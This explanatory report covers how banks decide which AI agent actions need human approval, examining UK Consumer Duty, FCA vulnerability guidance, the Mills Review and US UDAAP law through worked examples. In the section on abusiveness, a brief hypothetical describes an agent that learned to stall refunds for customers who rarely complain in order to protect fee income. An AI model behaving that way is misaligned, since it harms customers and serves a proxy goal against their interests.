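# Customer vulnerability and conduct rules in deciding which AI agent actions a bank must have a person approve

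## How banks decide which AI agent actions need a person's approval

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other computer systems as well as producing text. In a bank, these are mostly actions that call-centre and back-office staff routinely perform, such as refunding a fee, moving money between accounts, changing a limit or stopping a payment. A bank that gives this work to an agent has to decide how much control a person keeps over each type of action. It does this by sorting the actions into approval tiers, which are groups of actions subject to the same level of human control.

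A simple scheme has three tiers. In the lowest tier, the agent acts and nobody checks the action unless something goes wrong. In the middle tier, the agent acts and a person later checks every action or a sample of them. In the highest tier, the agent prepares the action and waits for a person to approve it. Checks before and after the action both count as human review, as long as the reviewer has the power to change or stop what the agent is doing.

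Conduct rules, which govern how a firm treats its customers, make harm to the customer a factor, along with money, in deciding which AI agent actions need a person's approval. In the UK, the Consumer Duty has required firms since July 2023 to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. In the US, federal law forbids unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices in consumer finance.

### Where the tier takes effect

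For example, a customer might write in the bank's app that a £25 charge looks wrong. The agent reads the message, looks up the account, compares the charge with the bank's fee policy and decides to refund it. It then sends a request, with an account number and an amount, to the payment system. The approval tier applies at this last step. Software between the agent and the payment system looks up the type of action, then either lets the request through, lets it through and queues a copy for checking, or holds it until a member of staff decides.

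The agent may also stop and ask for help on its own. That is useful, but a bank can't rely on it as the main control, because an agent that has misread a case will often misjudge whether the case needs a person's review.

Many older banking systems move money without anyone approving each payment. With a standing order, for example, the customer sets the amount and date in advance. An AI agent decides how to do a task, including which tools to use and when to involve a person. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, Mills (2026) uses that freedom to distinguish real agents from rules-based workflows that vendors have relabelled as "agentic".

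Agents of this sort are new to customer accounts. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Reuters, December 2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers, a big step from the back-office uses that banks had favoured until then. Starling's planned tool would set up standing orders and spending trackers at a customer's request. In July 2026 Mills cited an industry survey in which more than half the respondents were piloting or deploying agents, though mostly for limited jobs and under human oversight.

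The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, then set out its expectations in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the regulator worries most about agents that start transactions, move money or arrange borrowing at speed and scale. It holds the firm and its senior managers responsible even when a supplier built the system, and it expects them to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls will manage those risks in real time. A few days later, O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. Banks still largely have to decide for themselves where to set those limits.

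### Why money and reversibility come first

Monetary value is the easiest criterion to start with. Banks already set authority limits for human staff. A call-centre worker, for example, can refund up to a set sum and must ask a supervisor to approve anything larger. Banks can apply the same limits to an agent with little effort, because almost every payment record already includes the amount. A rule that holds any payment over £5,000 for approval takes a line or two of code, and an auditor can test it in an afternoon.

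Reversibility comes next because it changes what a mistake costs. If the bank can undo an error, it loses little beyond the labour of undoing it. A payment to a stranger's account may be beyond recovery within minutes. Put together, the two give a rough formula:

expected loss to the bank = chance of an error × amount × share the bank cannot recover

Suppose the agent gets one action in 500 wrong. A £25 refund that the bank cannot recover then has an expected loss of 5p, which is less than any human check would cost. A £12,000 payment to an outside account, half of it unrecoverable, has an expected loss of £12, enough to pay for several minutes of somebody's time. If the £12,000 only moves between two accounts of the same customer, nearly all of it is recoverable, so there is little reason for a check.

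This is a sensible way to protect the bank's money, but the formula includes only the bank's losses. It leaves out the harm to a customer who goes a month without insurance, or who can't buy food because a card has stopped working, unless the bank later pays compensation.

### The Mills Review

The FCA's Board asked Sheldon Mills to review how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, and the Mills Review came out in July 2026. It describes AI's growing autonomy by the role left to the human, using five roles that Mills drew from a 2025 paper by Feng and colleagues, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The role names describe the person, so at the "consultant" level the AI leads and the human gives guidance.

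| The person's role | What the AI does | Example in Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand with a defined task | Summarises product terms |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares savings products as the user refines the request |
| Consultant | Leads, and asks the person for guidance | Builds a switching plan and asks for preferences |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions; the person signs off key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval |
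| Observer | Acts within limits set in advance; the person monitors | Carries out actions and logs them for review |

In the highest approval tier, a member of staff is the approver and must approve an action before the agent takes it. In the other two tiers, the agent acts first and staff are observers. These two tiers differ only in how closely staff check the action afterwards. Mills does not expect every use of AI to move through the whole spectrum.

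The person approving the agent's action in these examples is sometimes the customer. In one of the review's examples at the approver level, an agent switches a customer's savings while the customer authorises each step. In another, an agent drafts a report of suspicious activity and a bank analyst approves the filing. A customer who taps "confirm" has given consent, but may have misunderstood the proposal. Approval tiers concern the bank's own checks, such as the analyst's approval.

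Mills predicts that retail finance will adopt a "risk-tiered model", in which AI has more freedom with everyday tasks that a firm can easily undo. He calls for tighter control where an action is "high value or material to a customer outcome". The "or" makes the effect on the customer a separate reason for control, which can apply even when very little money is at stake. The passage does not define "material", but the review mentions actions that affect access to a product. Elsewhere it describes decisions to extend credit, pay a claim or uphold a complaint as consequential. The control could be approval beforehand, supervision while a process runs, or review of exceptions only.

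This forecast and advice come from a review written for the FCA's Board. They create no rules, but they show what informed people close to the regulator tend to think.

A bank has to focus its reviewers' attention where it does the most good, because sending every action to a person is not a solution either. Mills warns that human oversight is "not a simple safeguard", because it weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on the AI's output.

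### Six actions at an illustrative bank

A hypothetical bank has 1,000,000 customers, and its AI agents take 200,000 actions a week. If a person had to approve just 1% of those actions, staff would have to review 2,000 cases a week. Six of the actions range from trivial to serious.

| Action | Money involved | How the bank undoes it | What may have happened to the customer by then |
|---|---|---|---|
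| Refund a £25 fee | £25 | Charges the fee again | Very little |
| Move £12,000 between the customer's own accounts | £12,000 | Moves it back | Usually nothing; a bill may bounce if the money left the account that pays it |
| Cancel a home insurance direct debit | One premium | Helps the customer and insurer set it up again | The cover may have lapsed, leaving a fire or flood uninsured |
| Switch statements from paper to digital | None | Switches back | A customer who does not go online has lost sight of the account |
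| Cut an overdraft limit by £300 | £300 of credit | Restores the limit | Refused payments, perhaps for rent or food |
| Block an account on suspicion of fraud | None | Lifts the block | No access to wages or cash |

Suppose the bank holds every action worth more than £1,000 for a person's approval. Of the six actions, only the transfer would be held, and it is one of the least harmful. A £250 threshold would also hold the overdraft cut. To hold the insurance cancellation, the bank would have to lower the threshold to the price of a monthly premium, and it would then also hold many small refunds. No threshold above zero would hold the switch to digital statements or the fraud block, because neither moves any money.

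Considering reversibility corrects part of this ranking by moving the £12,000 transfer down to where it belongs, but it helps less with the other actions. The bank can undo all six in its own records, most of them with a few keystrokes, but it cannot undo what happened in the meantime. If an agent cancels the direct debit for a customer's home insurance and the home floods a week before the bank sets up a new one, the new direct debit will not cover the damage.

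Requiring approval for the fraud block can also harm the customer. If the suspicion is right, a thief may empty the account while the request waits in a queue, so adding this control may leave the customer less protected. Any method that scores harm to the customer separately from money has to allow for the harm this delay can cause.

How long harm goes uncorrected depends heavily on the customer. Some would notice a cancelled direct debit the same evening and ring the bank, but a customer who never opens the app could miss it. The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021) says that some vulnerable consumers are less able to check their statements regularly, and so less likely to spot unusual transactions. It adds that people whose mental health has affected how they deal with others are often reluctant to raise problems with their providers. A tier that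 relies on checking actions afterwards depends partly on complaints, which these customers may not make.

### What the FCA means by vulnerability

The FCA defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The definition puts part of the cause in the firm's own conduct. It groups the circumstances that raise the risk, which it calls characteristics of vulnerability, under four drivers:

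- Health: conditions or illnesses that affect day-to-day tasks, such as a visual impairment.
- Life events: bereavement, for example, or the loss of a job.
- Resilience: a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks, as when someone has hardly any savings.
- Capability: low knowledge of money matters or low confidence in managing them, or weak skills in a related area, such as using digital services.

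Each driver of vulnerability matters more for some of the bank's six actions than for others. Low savings make the £300 overdraft cut dangerous but have little to do with the format of a statement, whereas poor digital skills matter for the format and have little to do with the overdraft cut. A recently widowed customer whose husband handled the household bills may not know that the insurance direct debit existed, let alone that an agent has cancelled it.

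The regulator describes vulnerability as a spectrum of risk that includes every customer, and people move along it during their lives. Heightened vulnerability can be as short as a hospital stay or last for years, as when long unemployment reduces someone's finances. Characteristics of vulnerability can also compound one another. For example, a relationship breakdown may lead to mental ill-health, and low confidence with money then makes both harder to manage.

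The FCA estimated that 46% of UK adults, or 24.1 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in February 2020. In its pandemic survey that October, the figure was 53%. So about half of adults have such a characteristic, and the share can change noticeably within a year. According to the guidance, many of these people will not suffer harm, especially if firms treat them with appropriate care.

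### Characteristics, flags and support needs

An agent works from a customer's record and cannot observe the customer's circumstances directly. The record may include a vulnerability flag, which marks that a characteristic of vulnerability may be present. The customer may have told the bank about the circumstance, or the bank may have inferred it, for example from a change in spending. A support need, by contrast, is what the customer needs the bank to do differently.

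One of the FCA's case studies shows the difference between a characteristic, a support need and a flag. A man with cancer wanted to know why his bank was charging him for his overdraft. He was ill, the hospital had poor phone reception, and he did not want to talk, so he wrote to the bank through its app and got a reply there. He disliked the answer but was happy with how the bank had dealt with him. His characteristic was a serious illness, and his support need was to communicate in writing. A flag would be whatever the bank then put on his record, perhaps a code reading "health".

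A customer's vulnerability flag can easily be missing or out of date. A customer who has never mentioned their failing eyesight has no flag, and a flag that staff set during a hospital stay may still be on the record two years after the customer recovered. Even when the flag is accurate, a customer with a long-term condition may want only the bank's ordinary service.

An agent can often make better use of a customer's support need than of the reason for it. The FCA asks firms to have systems that "note and retrieve information about a customer's needs". If the record lists "needs paper statements", the agent can leave the statements as they are without anyone's review. If it lists only "health", somebody must still work out whether the illness affects how the customer reads a statement.

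The FCA suggests that firms avoid the label "vulnerable" when they deal with customers, since many would not want it applied to them. An AI agent that writes its own messages could unintentionally use the label when explaining to a customer why a member of staff must approve the request first.

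## What UK conduct rules ask of an action taken by an AI agent

The FCA has no separate conduct rules for AI agents. If an agent cancels a direct debit, the bank has the same obligations to the customer as if a member of staff had done it, and most of those obligations come from the Consumer Duty. The Duty and the FCA's guidance on vulnerable customers require the bank to anticipate how an action could harm customers and to guard against that harm. Having a person approve the action is one way to do this, but neither requires it simply because the customer is vulnerable.

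### How the Consumer Duty is built

In the FCA's Handbook, provisions marked R are rules, which bind the firm, and those marked G are guidance on how to read or follow the rules. The Consumer Duty consists of Principle 12 and the chapter PRIN 2A. The FCA's *Targeted Clarifications of Handbook Materials Instrument 2026* (2026) made "Consumer Duty" their formal name in June 2026 but did not change the central obligations.

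Principle 12 requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." The FCA's *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty* sets out three "cross-cutting" rules for doing so: a firm must act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives. A firm that meets all three has met Principle 12. More detailed rules cover four outcomes: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. These rules help to define the cross-cutting rules but do not exhaust them, so a bank could follow every detailed rule on communications and still breach the Duty by causing harm it should have foreseen.

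The standard is what a prudent firm would do if it carried on the same activity and took proper account of its customers' needs. The cross-cutting rules apply to the target market (the customers a product is for) when a firm designs something, and to the individual customer when it deals with one. Approval tiers involve both, because the bank designs its scheme for 1,000,000 customers and an agent then applies it to one person's account, which may already have a note of a recent bereavement. A scheme that sorts actions only by type can be reasonable for the customer base and still fail that person.

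### Good faith and customers' objectives

Good faith means honesty, fair and open dealing, and acting in line with what customers reasonably expect. The FCA gives an example of bad faith that is directly relevant to approval tiers, in which a firm, without an objective justification, carries out the same activity faster or to a higher standard when it benefits than when the customer does.

Suppose the agent can charge the £25 fee instantly, but a refund has to wait two days for a member of staff. The bank might reply that charging and refunding are different activities, or that refunds attract abuse, and either could be a fair answer. The answer is weak if its only reason is that refunds cost money. A firm is also unlikely to meet the rules on consumer support if it unreasonably delays payments it has already agreed to make.

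The rule on financial objectives also limits how much checking a bank can impose. A firm that provides a service without advice can assume that customers want to use and enjoy the full benefits of the product, unless it knows or should know otherwise. A customer who moves £12,000 from savings into a current account on the morning a house deposit is due wants the money there that morning. Holding the transfer for approval because of its size would hinder that objective. But if the customer had told the bank about a gambling problem and asked for help keeping the savings out of reach, the bank would know that the usual assumption was wrong.

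### What makes harm foreseeable

Before the Duty took effect, the law firm Browne Jacobson pointed out that PRIN 2A does not define "foreseeable harm". A bank has to work out the meaning from the surrounding provisions. Harm can come from an omission as well as an act, and the prudent-firm standard covers characteristics of vulnerability that the firm knows or should reasonably have known about.

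Anyone in banking knows that an insurer may end the cover of a customer who stops paying, so losing cover is a predictable result for any customer whose home insurance direct debit an agent cancels by mistake. The bank doesn't have to foresee the flood itself. If its notes show that the customer was widowed last month and that her husband handled the bills, the bank can also predict that she may not notice the cancellation, which makes the harm more likely to last.

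A bank can also foresee more harm as it gains experience. The FCA's guidance on the rule includes responding to emerging trends that show new sources of harm. For example, an agent might confuse a home insurance policy with an old phone policy from the same insurer. Good testing might have caught the first case, but the bank could perhaps claim that it was unforeseeable. The bank could no longer claim this by the tenth complaint about the same mistake.

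Scale makes it even harder for a bank to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. If the illustrative bank's agents get one action in 500 wrong, they make about 400 mistakes a week. The bank can't predict which customers will be affected, but it knows that some will be, and it can work out which types of mistake would do the most harm.

The rule does not require a firm to prevent all harm. A firm can leave customers with risks inherent in a product if it reasonably believes they understood and accepted them. The FCA's examples are repossession under a mortgage and a fall in the value of an investment. A software error is unlikely to count as an inherent risk of a current account. A bank could write that risk into its terms, but a clause deep in the small print would probably not help it much, because whether the bank's belief was reasonable depends partly on its communications and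 the customer's needs.

When a firm finds that it has caused foreseeable harm, it must act in good faith to put things right, with redress where appropriate. The bank can therefore have to bear some of the customer's loss.

### The four outcomes

**Products and services.** A bank must have a process for approving a new product, or a significant adaptation of one, before it reaches customers. It must test the product and assess the risks to customers with characteristics of vulnerability. The definition of a product includes services. Letting an agent cut overdraft limits without a customer's request could well count as a significant adaptation, though the rules set no threshold for what is significant.

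If it does count, the bank must find out in advance how a £300 cut would affect customers with almost no savings. If testing shows that the adapted product fails to meet the identified needs of a group of vulnerable customers in its target market, the bank must not launch it. "Approval" in these rules means approving the design before launch. The rules do not require anyone to approve each cut.

That work depends on knowing who the customers are. Panayi's *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review* reports on an FCA review based on an October 2025 survey of 38 firms. Some firms described their target markets in "simplistic or generic" terms. A bank that defines its overdraft market as "adults who need short-term borrowing" is unlikely to predict whom a cut will hurt.

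**Price and value.** A bank must ensure that what customers pay, including fees that arise only in some circumstances, is reasonable for what they get. It must also consider whether vulnerability makes customers less likely to get fair value. Suppose the agent refunds the £25 fee whenever a customer complains and the fee policy allows it. Every refund may be correct, while the customers who find it hardest to complain keep paying the fee. A reviewer who approved refunds one at a time would not see this, because customers who don't complain produce no refund to review.

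**Consumer understanding.** The bank must use channels that give customers a proper opportunity to review information, and must tailor its communications to their characteristics, including vulnerability. Both obligations apply when an agent switches a customer from paper to digital statements.

A further rule covers one-to-one dealings in a branch, on the phone or in "other interactive dialogue". Where appropriate, the firm must adapt what it tells the customer and ask whether the customer understands. A conversation with an agent in the bank's app seems to count, so the agent would have to ask what a branch clerk would ask. The FCA also takes it as a sign that customers did not understand a message if it prompts them to act and far fewer respond than the firm expected. A bank that plans to switch every customer who does not object should therefore not treat a lack of objections as good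 evidence that customers understood.

**Consumer support.** Customers must be able to use their product as they would reasonably expect, without unreasonable barriers. The bank must also build in "appropriate friction", which means steps that slow customers down enough to reduce the risk of harm and give them time to weigh their options. These steps do not count as unreasonable barriers.

The fraud block involves both requirements. Stopping a suspicious payment protects the customer, but the block becomes a barrier if it starts on a Friday evening and nobody can lift it until Monday. The rules would allow an agent to block the account at once if the customer could quickly reach someone able to lift the block.

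Human approval can serve as friction, though it only partly fits the wording. A staff check that the customer doesn't see may reduce the risk of harm, but it doesn't help the customer understand the choice. A plain warning, or a day's delay before the change takes effect, could do both without a reviewer.

### What the vulnerability guidance adds

The FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers (FG21/1) is more specific than the Duty about what good treatment involves, but it has less legal force. It uses "must" for what a principle or rule requires, "should" for an action a firm ought to consider, and "may" for one of several ways to comply. Firms do not have to take the specific actions it describes, but they do have to meet the standards behind them. In an enforcement case, the FCA may use the guidance to help judge whether a firm could have known at the time that its conduct fell short.

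The FCA wrote FG21/1 before the Duty existed and based it mainly on Principle 6, the older principle of treating customers fairly. Where the Duty applies, it replaces Principle 6. Under the FCA's Handbook, a firm that ignores FG21/1 in a way that would have breached Principle 6 has probably breached the Duty too, but a firm cannot rely on following the guidance as proof that it complies with the Duty. In March 2025 the FCA published a review of how firms treat customers in vulnerable circumstances and left FG21/1 unchanged. In July 2026 it added a note to its web page that some references in the guidance pre-date the Duty.

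When a firm stops paper statements, the FCA expects it to find out how this will affect vulnerable groups, explain the alternatives, and take extra care where a customer is very vulnerable or the potential harm is serious. This guidance is about a firm withdrawing a service, but a customer is in much the same position if an agent stops paper statements on their account alone.

The guidance also covers information that one part of a firm holds and another needs. In the FCA's example, a customer in debt tells one department about an illness, but the collections department never learns of it and doesn't change its approach, which makes things worse. An agent that can change an overdraft limit but cannot access notes from the customer's recent phone call could repeat that failure.

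Some of the FCA's suggestions give customers access to a person. It encourages firms with automated services to offer an "exit lane", so that a customer can pause or leave the process and get more help. Online tools can offer a human adviser when someone hesitates for a long time or enters inconsistent information. Larger firms may want specialist teams, with a "warm handover" in which staff introduce the customer to a specialist. None of these suggestions involves staff checking an agent's action before it reaches the payment system.

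The rules come closest to requiring a check before an action when customers may not be able to decide for themselves. If a firm doubts that a customer understands a product, or suspects that the customer lacks the capacity to decide or is acting because of fraud or coercion, it should assess whether to let the customer proceed. Most characteristics of vulnerability do not raise these concerns. The passage does not specify who or what should make the assessment, but a bank would probably be reluctant to leave a judgement about mental capacity to software.

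The FCA's later examples of good practice include firms that assess vulnerability at key decision points, such as when a customer joins, renews or falls into arrears, according to Financial Institutions News. For an AI agent, this would mean checking what the bank knows about a customer just before a consequential action, whether or not the customer's record is already flagged.

### A fine for standard treatment

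In October 2024 the FCA fined the car finance provider Volkswagen Financial Services (UK) £5,397,600 for failing to treat customers in financial difficulty fairly. The firm had not adequately considered customers' individual circumstances. In some cases it took back cars from vulnerable customers who needed them for work, without exploring other options, which risked making their finances worse. It also agreed to pay more than £21.5 million in redress to about 110,000 customers.

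The case did not concern AI agents, and it rested on older rules because the failings came before the Duty took effect. It is still relevant because it shows that a standard process can run as designed and be unfair. Repossession is an ordinary response when a customer stops paying, as is cutting an overdraft when risk rises. An agent that applied such a policy to every account could repeat this fault much faster than a collections team. Avoiding it requires considering the customer's circumstances, so human approval would help only if the reviewer did that.

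### Vulnerable victims of fraud

Fraud reimbursement is one area where a customer's vulnerability directly changes the result. The 2021 guidance referred firms to a voluntary code on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator made reimbursement mandatory for most victims, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost equally.

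A bank can refuse to reimburse a fraud victim who was grossly negligent, and can deduct an excess of up to £100 from a reimbursement. It can do neither if the victim's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves from the fraud.

Suppose two customers each ignore several clear warnings and send £12,000 to a criminal. The bank may be able to refuse to reimburse the first for gross negligence. If the second was vulnerable in the relevant way, the bank must reimburse the full amount and bear half of it, £6,000, itself. This gives the bank a financial reason to check risky payments more closely when it knows the customer is vulnerable. But the reimbursement rules mostly determine who bears the loss afterwards, and they do not require a person to approve these payments.

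### What the FCA has said about AI

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA is not introducing new rules for AI, and existing rules such as the Consumer Duty still apply. Many firms welcomed this approach but struggled to see how rules written for other circumstances applied to AI. A parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026.

The FCA responded on 19 October with a web page, *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The examples come from supervision, work with industry and the FCA's own AI testing programmes. According to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, carried in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the page covers three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The examples are meant to help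 firms apply the existing framework and add no binding requirements. But Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision and advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples.

Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone similarly took the FCA's paper to mean that controls matter most where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers, according to Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*. O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, highlighted the danger of depending too much on suppliers. This matters to a bank that buys its agent, because the Duty's rules on customer support apply even when a firm outsources its dealings with customers. Lawyers in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* predicted enforcement over failings they said the regulator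 had detected at more than 200 companies.

In its 24 November statement specifically on agents, the FCA held firms and their senior managers responsible for the systems they use. It also referred to the obligations under the Duty to avoid foreseeable harm, give consumers the information they need and support their objectives. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations*, stressed the warning that firms must communicate transparently. Albu's detailed summary includes no requirement for a person to approve an agent's actions and no separate expectation about vulnerable customers. Firms choose their own controls, which must manage the risks under stress as well as in normal conditions.

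The statement also covered customers who use their own AI agents to deal with the bank. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and how the customer can get support if something goes wrong. Customers' use of agents could make vulnerability harder to notice. A bank that offers a human adviser to people who hesitate or contradict themselves may not see those signs when software acts for a confused customer.

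### Why autonomy makes compliance harder to show

Mills considers the regulatory framework, including the Duty, sound. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, also expects the Duty to stay as it is, with some clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. Mills sees the difficulty as one of evidence. As people move from approving actions to observing them, accountability becomes harder to trace, and deeper problems arise with consent, audit and redress.

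AI models can give different answers to similar questions, and a firm may need to show why it treated one customer differently from another. Mills warns that a useful answer is not enough if the firm cannot reconstruct the basis for it. An agent might, for example, cut two customers' overdrafts by £300 and leave a third customer's unchanged. The Duty permits different treatment, and sometimes calls for it, because customers have different needs. But unless the bank can show that the third customer kept the overdraft because of a recorded need, it cannot tell whether the difference in treatment reflects the customers' needs or chance.

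A model's performance can drift as products and customers' behaviour change, so test results from January may be of little use in judging an action in September. A model that keeps learning after launch is also harder to test and audit. The Duty requires firms to monitor the outcomes their customers get, so the bank needs evidence that is still valid when the agent acts.

Human approval helps with this, because somebody makes an identifiable decision at a known time. It helps much less if the firm records only that a reviewer clicked "approve". Mills therefore asks firms to decide what reviewers should see and how to record any challenge they raise.

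### Whether any rule requires a person's approval

The sources differ in legal force, and each comes close to human approval at a different point.

| Source | Legal force | Nearest approach to human approval for vulnerable customers |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty, provisions marked R | Binding | "Appropriate friction"; tailoring one-to-one communications to the customer |
| Consumer Duty, provisions marked G | Guidance on the rules | Greater care at stages when customers are especially exposed, such as arrears |
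| FG21/1 | Guidance; the principles behind it bind | Assessing whether to proceed if capacity is in doubt; offering a human adviser |
| FCA publications of October and November 2026 | Examples and expectations under existing rules | Understanding an agent's autonomy and the controls it needs |
| Mills | Advice to the FCA | Stronger control where an action is material to a customer's outcome |
| Law firms and trade press | Commentary | Warnings about removing human support |

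The last row includes the view of the law firm Linklaters, which sees a particular risk for vulnerable customers where automation removes human support that would have helped them. The concern is reasonable, but it is the firm's reading of the FCA's position and has no legal force.

The best argument that the Duty implicitly requires human approval relies on the rule on foreseeable harm, but that rule lets the bank choose how to avoid the harm. Suppose the bank's tests show that its agent often misidentifies insurance payments, and its notes show that a customer was recently widowed and is struggling with the household bills. If the agent cancels her home insurance with no safeguard, the bank has probably breached the Duty. The bank could have had a person approve the cancellation, but it could also have barred the agent from cancelling insurance payments, or had it confirm the policy with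 the customer and wait a few days. Human approval would become necessary in practice only if nothing else worked, and the bank would have to discover that from its own testing.

The rules leave the bank to decide what amount of money or degree of harm requires a person to step in, and how accurate a vulnerability flag must be. They do not forbid an agent to act on a vulnerable customer's account. The FCA expects a prudent firm to ask whether its preferred solution works for all affected customers, and what else might help those it does not suit. A bank that sends every flagged customer's request to a queue would have to ask the same about the queue, since some of those customers would only get slower service. Separate duties under the Equality Act may require the bank to adjust its service for disabled customers.

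Having a person approve an action does not guarantee compliance either. In one of the FCA's case studies of poor practice, a broker sold credit to an elderly woman in her home. The lender's staff made a follow-up call to her before releasing the loan. The lender knew she was vulnerable and arranged another call to confirm her decision. She changed her mind several times over the calls, then agreed, and the lender went ahead. She turned out to have dementia, and the lender wrote off the loan after her daughter and a lawyer intervened.

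## What US rules on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices ask

The U.S. Code's *Specific Bureau Authorities* (2024) bars companies that offer consumer financial products from unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP). Congress passed this ban in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to enforce it. The US has no equivalent of the Consumer Duty's general obligation to deliver good outcomes, and no national guidance on vulnerable customers as a whole. The ban does not require a person to approve an action in advance, but it affects which of an agent's actions a bank can safely leave unchecked.

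The ban also covers service providers, so a supplier that runs a bank's AI agent may have to answer to the regulator directly.

An older law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, forbids unfair and deceptive practices but does not mention abusive ones. The FDIC (2024), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, covers both laws in its examination procedures. Much of the detail on what counts as unfair or deceptive comes from policy statements the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 1980 and 1983.

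### Unfairness

A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions: consumers suffer substantial injury or probably will, they cannot reasonably avoid it, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Because likely injury is enough, a regulator can act before any harm happens.

Substantial injury usually means lost money. In its 1980 statement, the FTC said that distress alone would not ordinarily be enough, but that a small harm to a large number of people could be. Suppose a fault in the illustrative bank's agent wrongly denies a £25 refund to 40,000 of its 1,000,000 customers. Together they lose £1 million, but an approval rule based on the value of each action would not catch this.

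Whether customers can avoid an injury depends partly on who they are. If the agent emails customers that their paper statements will stop unless they object, anyone who reads email every day can easily object in time. A customer who never goes online may only find out when the statements stop coming. The FTC recognised in 1980 that some buyers are easier to exploit, and gave the example of bogus cures sold to people with cancer.

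A regulator can treat established public policy as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main reason for finding it unfair. A general wish to protect older or poorer customers is therefore not enough, and the practice must also meet the three conditions.

### Deception

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably, and if the point it misleads them about is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. A practice can be deceptive even if the bank does not intend to mislead anyone. Leaving out information can be as deceptive as making a false statement.

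Under its 1983 statement, the FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group, such as older people or the terminally ill, from the viewpoint of a reasonable member of that group. Suppose the agent moves customers to digital statements with the message "We've made your statements easier to find". Regular users of the app would probably understand that their paper statements had stopped. If the bank sends the message mainly to customers over 75 who have never logged in, the test is how a reasonable person in that group would understand it, and many would not realise that the paper statements had stopped.

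An agent's messages about human review can also mislead customers. If the agent tells a customer that "a colleague has looked at your case" when the colleague approved 200 cases in ten minutes without opening them, the customer may decide not to complain.

### Abusiveness

A practice can be abusive in two ways. The first is to interfere materially with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of a product. The second is to take unreasonable advantage of one of the following:

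- the consumer's lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions
- the consumer's inability to protect their own interests when choosing or using the product
- the consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests

The wording does not require a regulator to prove substantial injury or to weigh the benefits, as it must for unfairness.

A consumer's inability to protect their own interests is the part of the UDAAP tests closest to the FCA's idea of vulnerability. Dementia could cause this inability, but so could a bank's own procedures, if they leave every customer without a way to object.

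The phrase "taking advantage" suggests that the bank gains something. If an agent cancels a widow's home insurance by mistake, the bank gains nothing, so the cancellation is hard to call abusive even if it is unfair. The phrase better fits an agent that the bank trained to protect its fee income and that learned to stall refunds for customers who rarely complain.

### The unfairness test on an account block

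Suppose US law applied to the illustrative bank. At six on a Friday evening, its agent detects a login from a new phone, followed by three large payments, and blocks the account. The customer has just bought the phone and is paying a builder. Her wages arrive that night, but she can't use them.

The test starts with the injury, which depends mostly on how long the block lasts. A customer locked out for two weeks may miss her rent and pay late fees on other accounts, but she has probably lost nothing if the bank lifts the block within the hour.

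She had no warning, so she could not have avoided the block. Whether she could have avoided the harm that followed depends on the bank. She can limit that harm if the app tells her what has happened and connects her to someone who can check her identity and lift the block. A deaf customer cannot limit it in this way if her only option is a phone line.

The last step is to weigh the benefits. Suppose that of every 100 blocks, 80 stop a thief and 20 affect honest customers. In the first hour the blocks do a lot of good, because that is when a thief would empty the accounts, and the 20 honest customers suffer little. By the tenth day the bank has had plenty of time to tell the two groups apart, and continuing the blocks only harms the 20. The test counts benefits to consumers and to competition, but part of the benefit here goes to the bank, because it must usually refund most of what a thief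 takes if the customer reports it promptly.

An instant block followed by a quick human review would therefore have a good chance of passing the test, but the block would probably fail if nobody reviewed it for two weeks. Requiring a person to approve the block first would only give a thief more time.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

The CFPB applied the test to frozen accounts twice in 2022. In both cases an automated system helped decide who lost access to their money, though neither case involved AI agents.

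In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards for 12 states. When a cardholder reported a payment they hadn't made, staff might check where it took place, watch footage from the cash machine or contact the cardholder. Reports surged that summer. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank, the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators in September. If a claim met any of them, the bank rejected it and, for most of the period, also froze the account.

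The filter flagged claims from more than 100,000 cardholders, and by June 2021 the bank had used it to reject about 188,000 claims without further investigation. Some people went months without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility payments, and others faced eviction or had their cars repossessed.

In California, most customers with frozen accounts had to prove their identity through the state's employment agency, which resolved only 1% of incoming calls in August 2020. The bank made exceptions only for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media. That would have favoured customers who knew how to get help.

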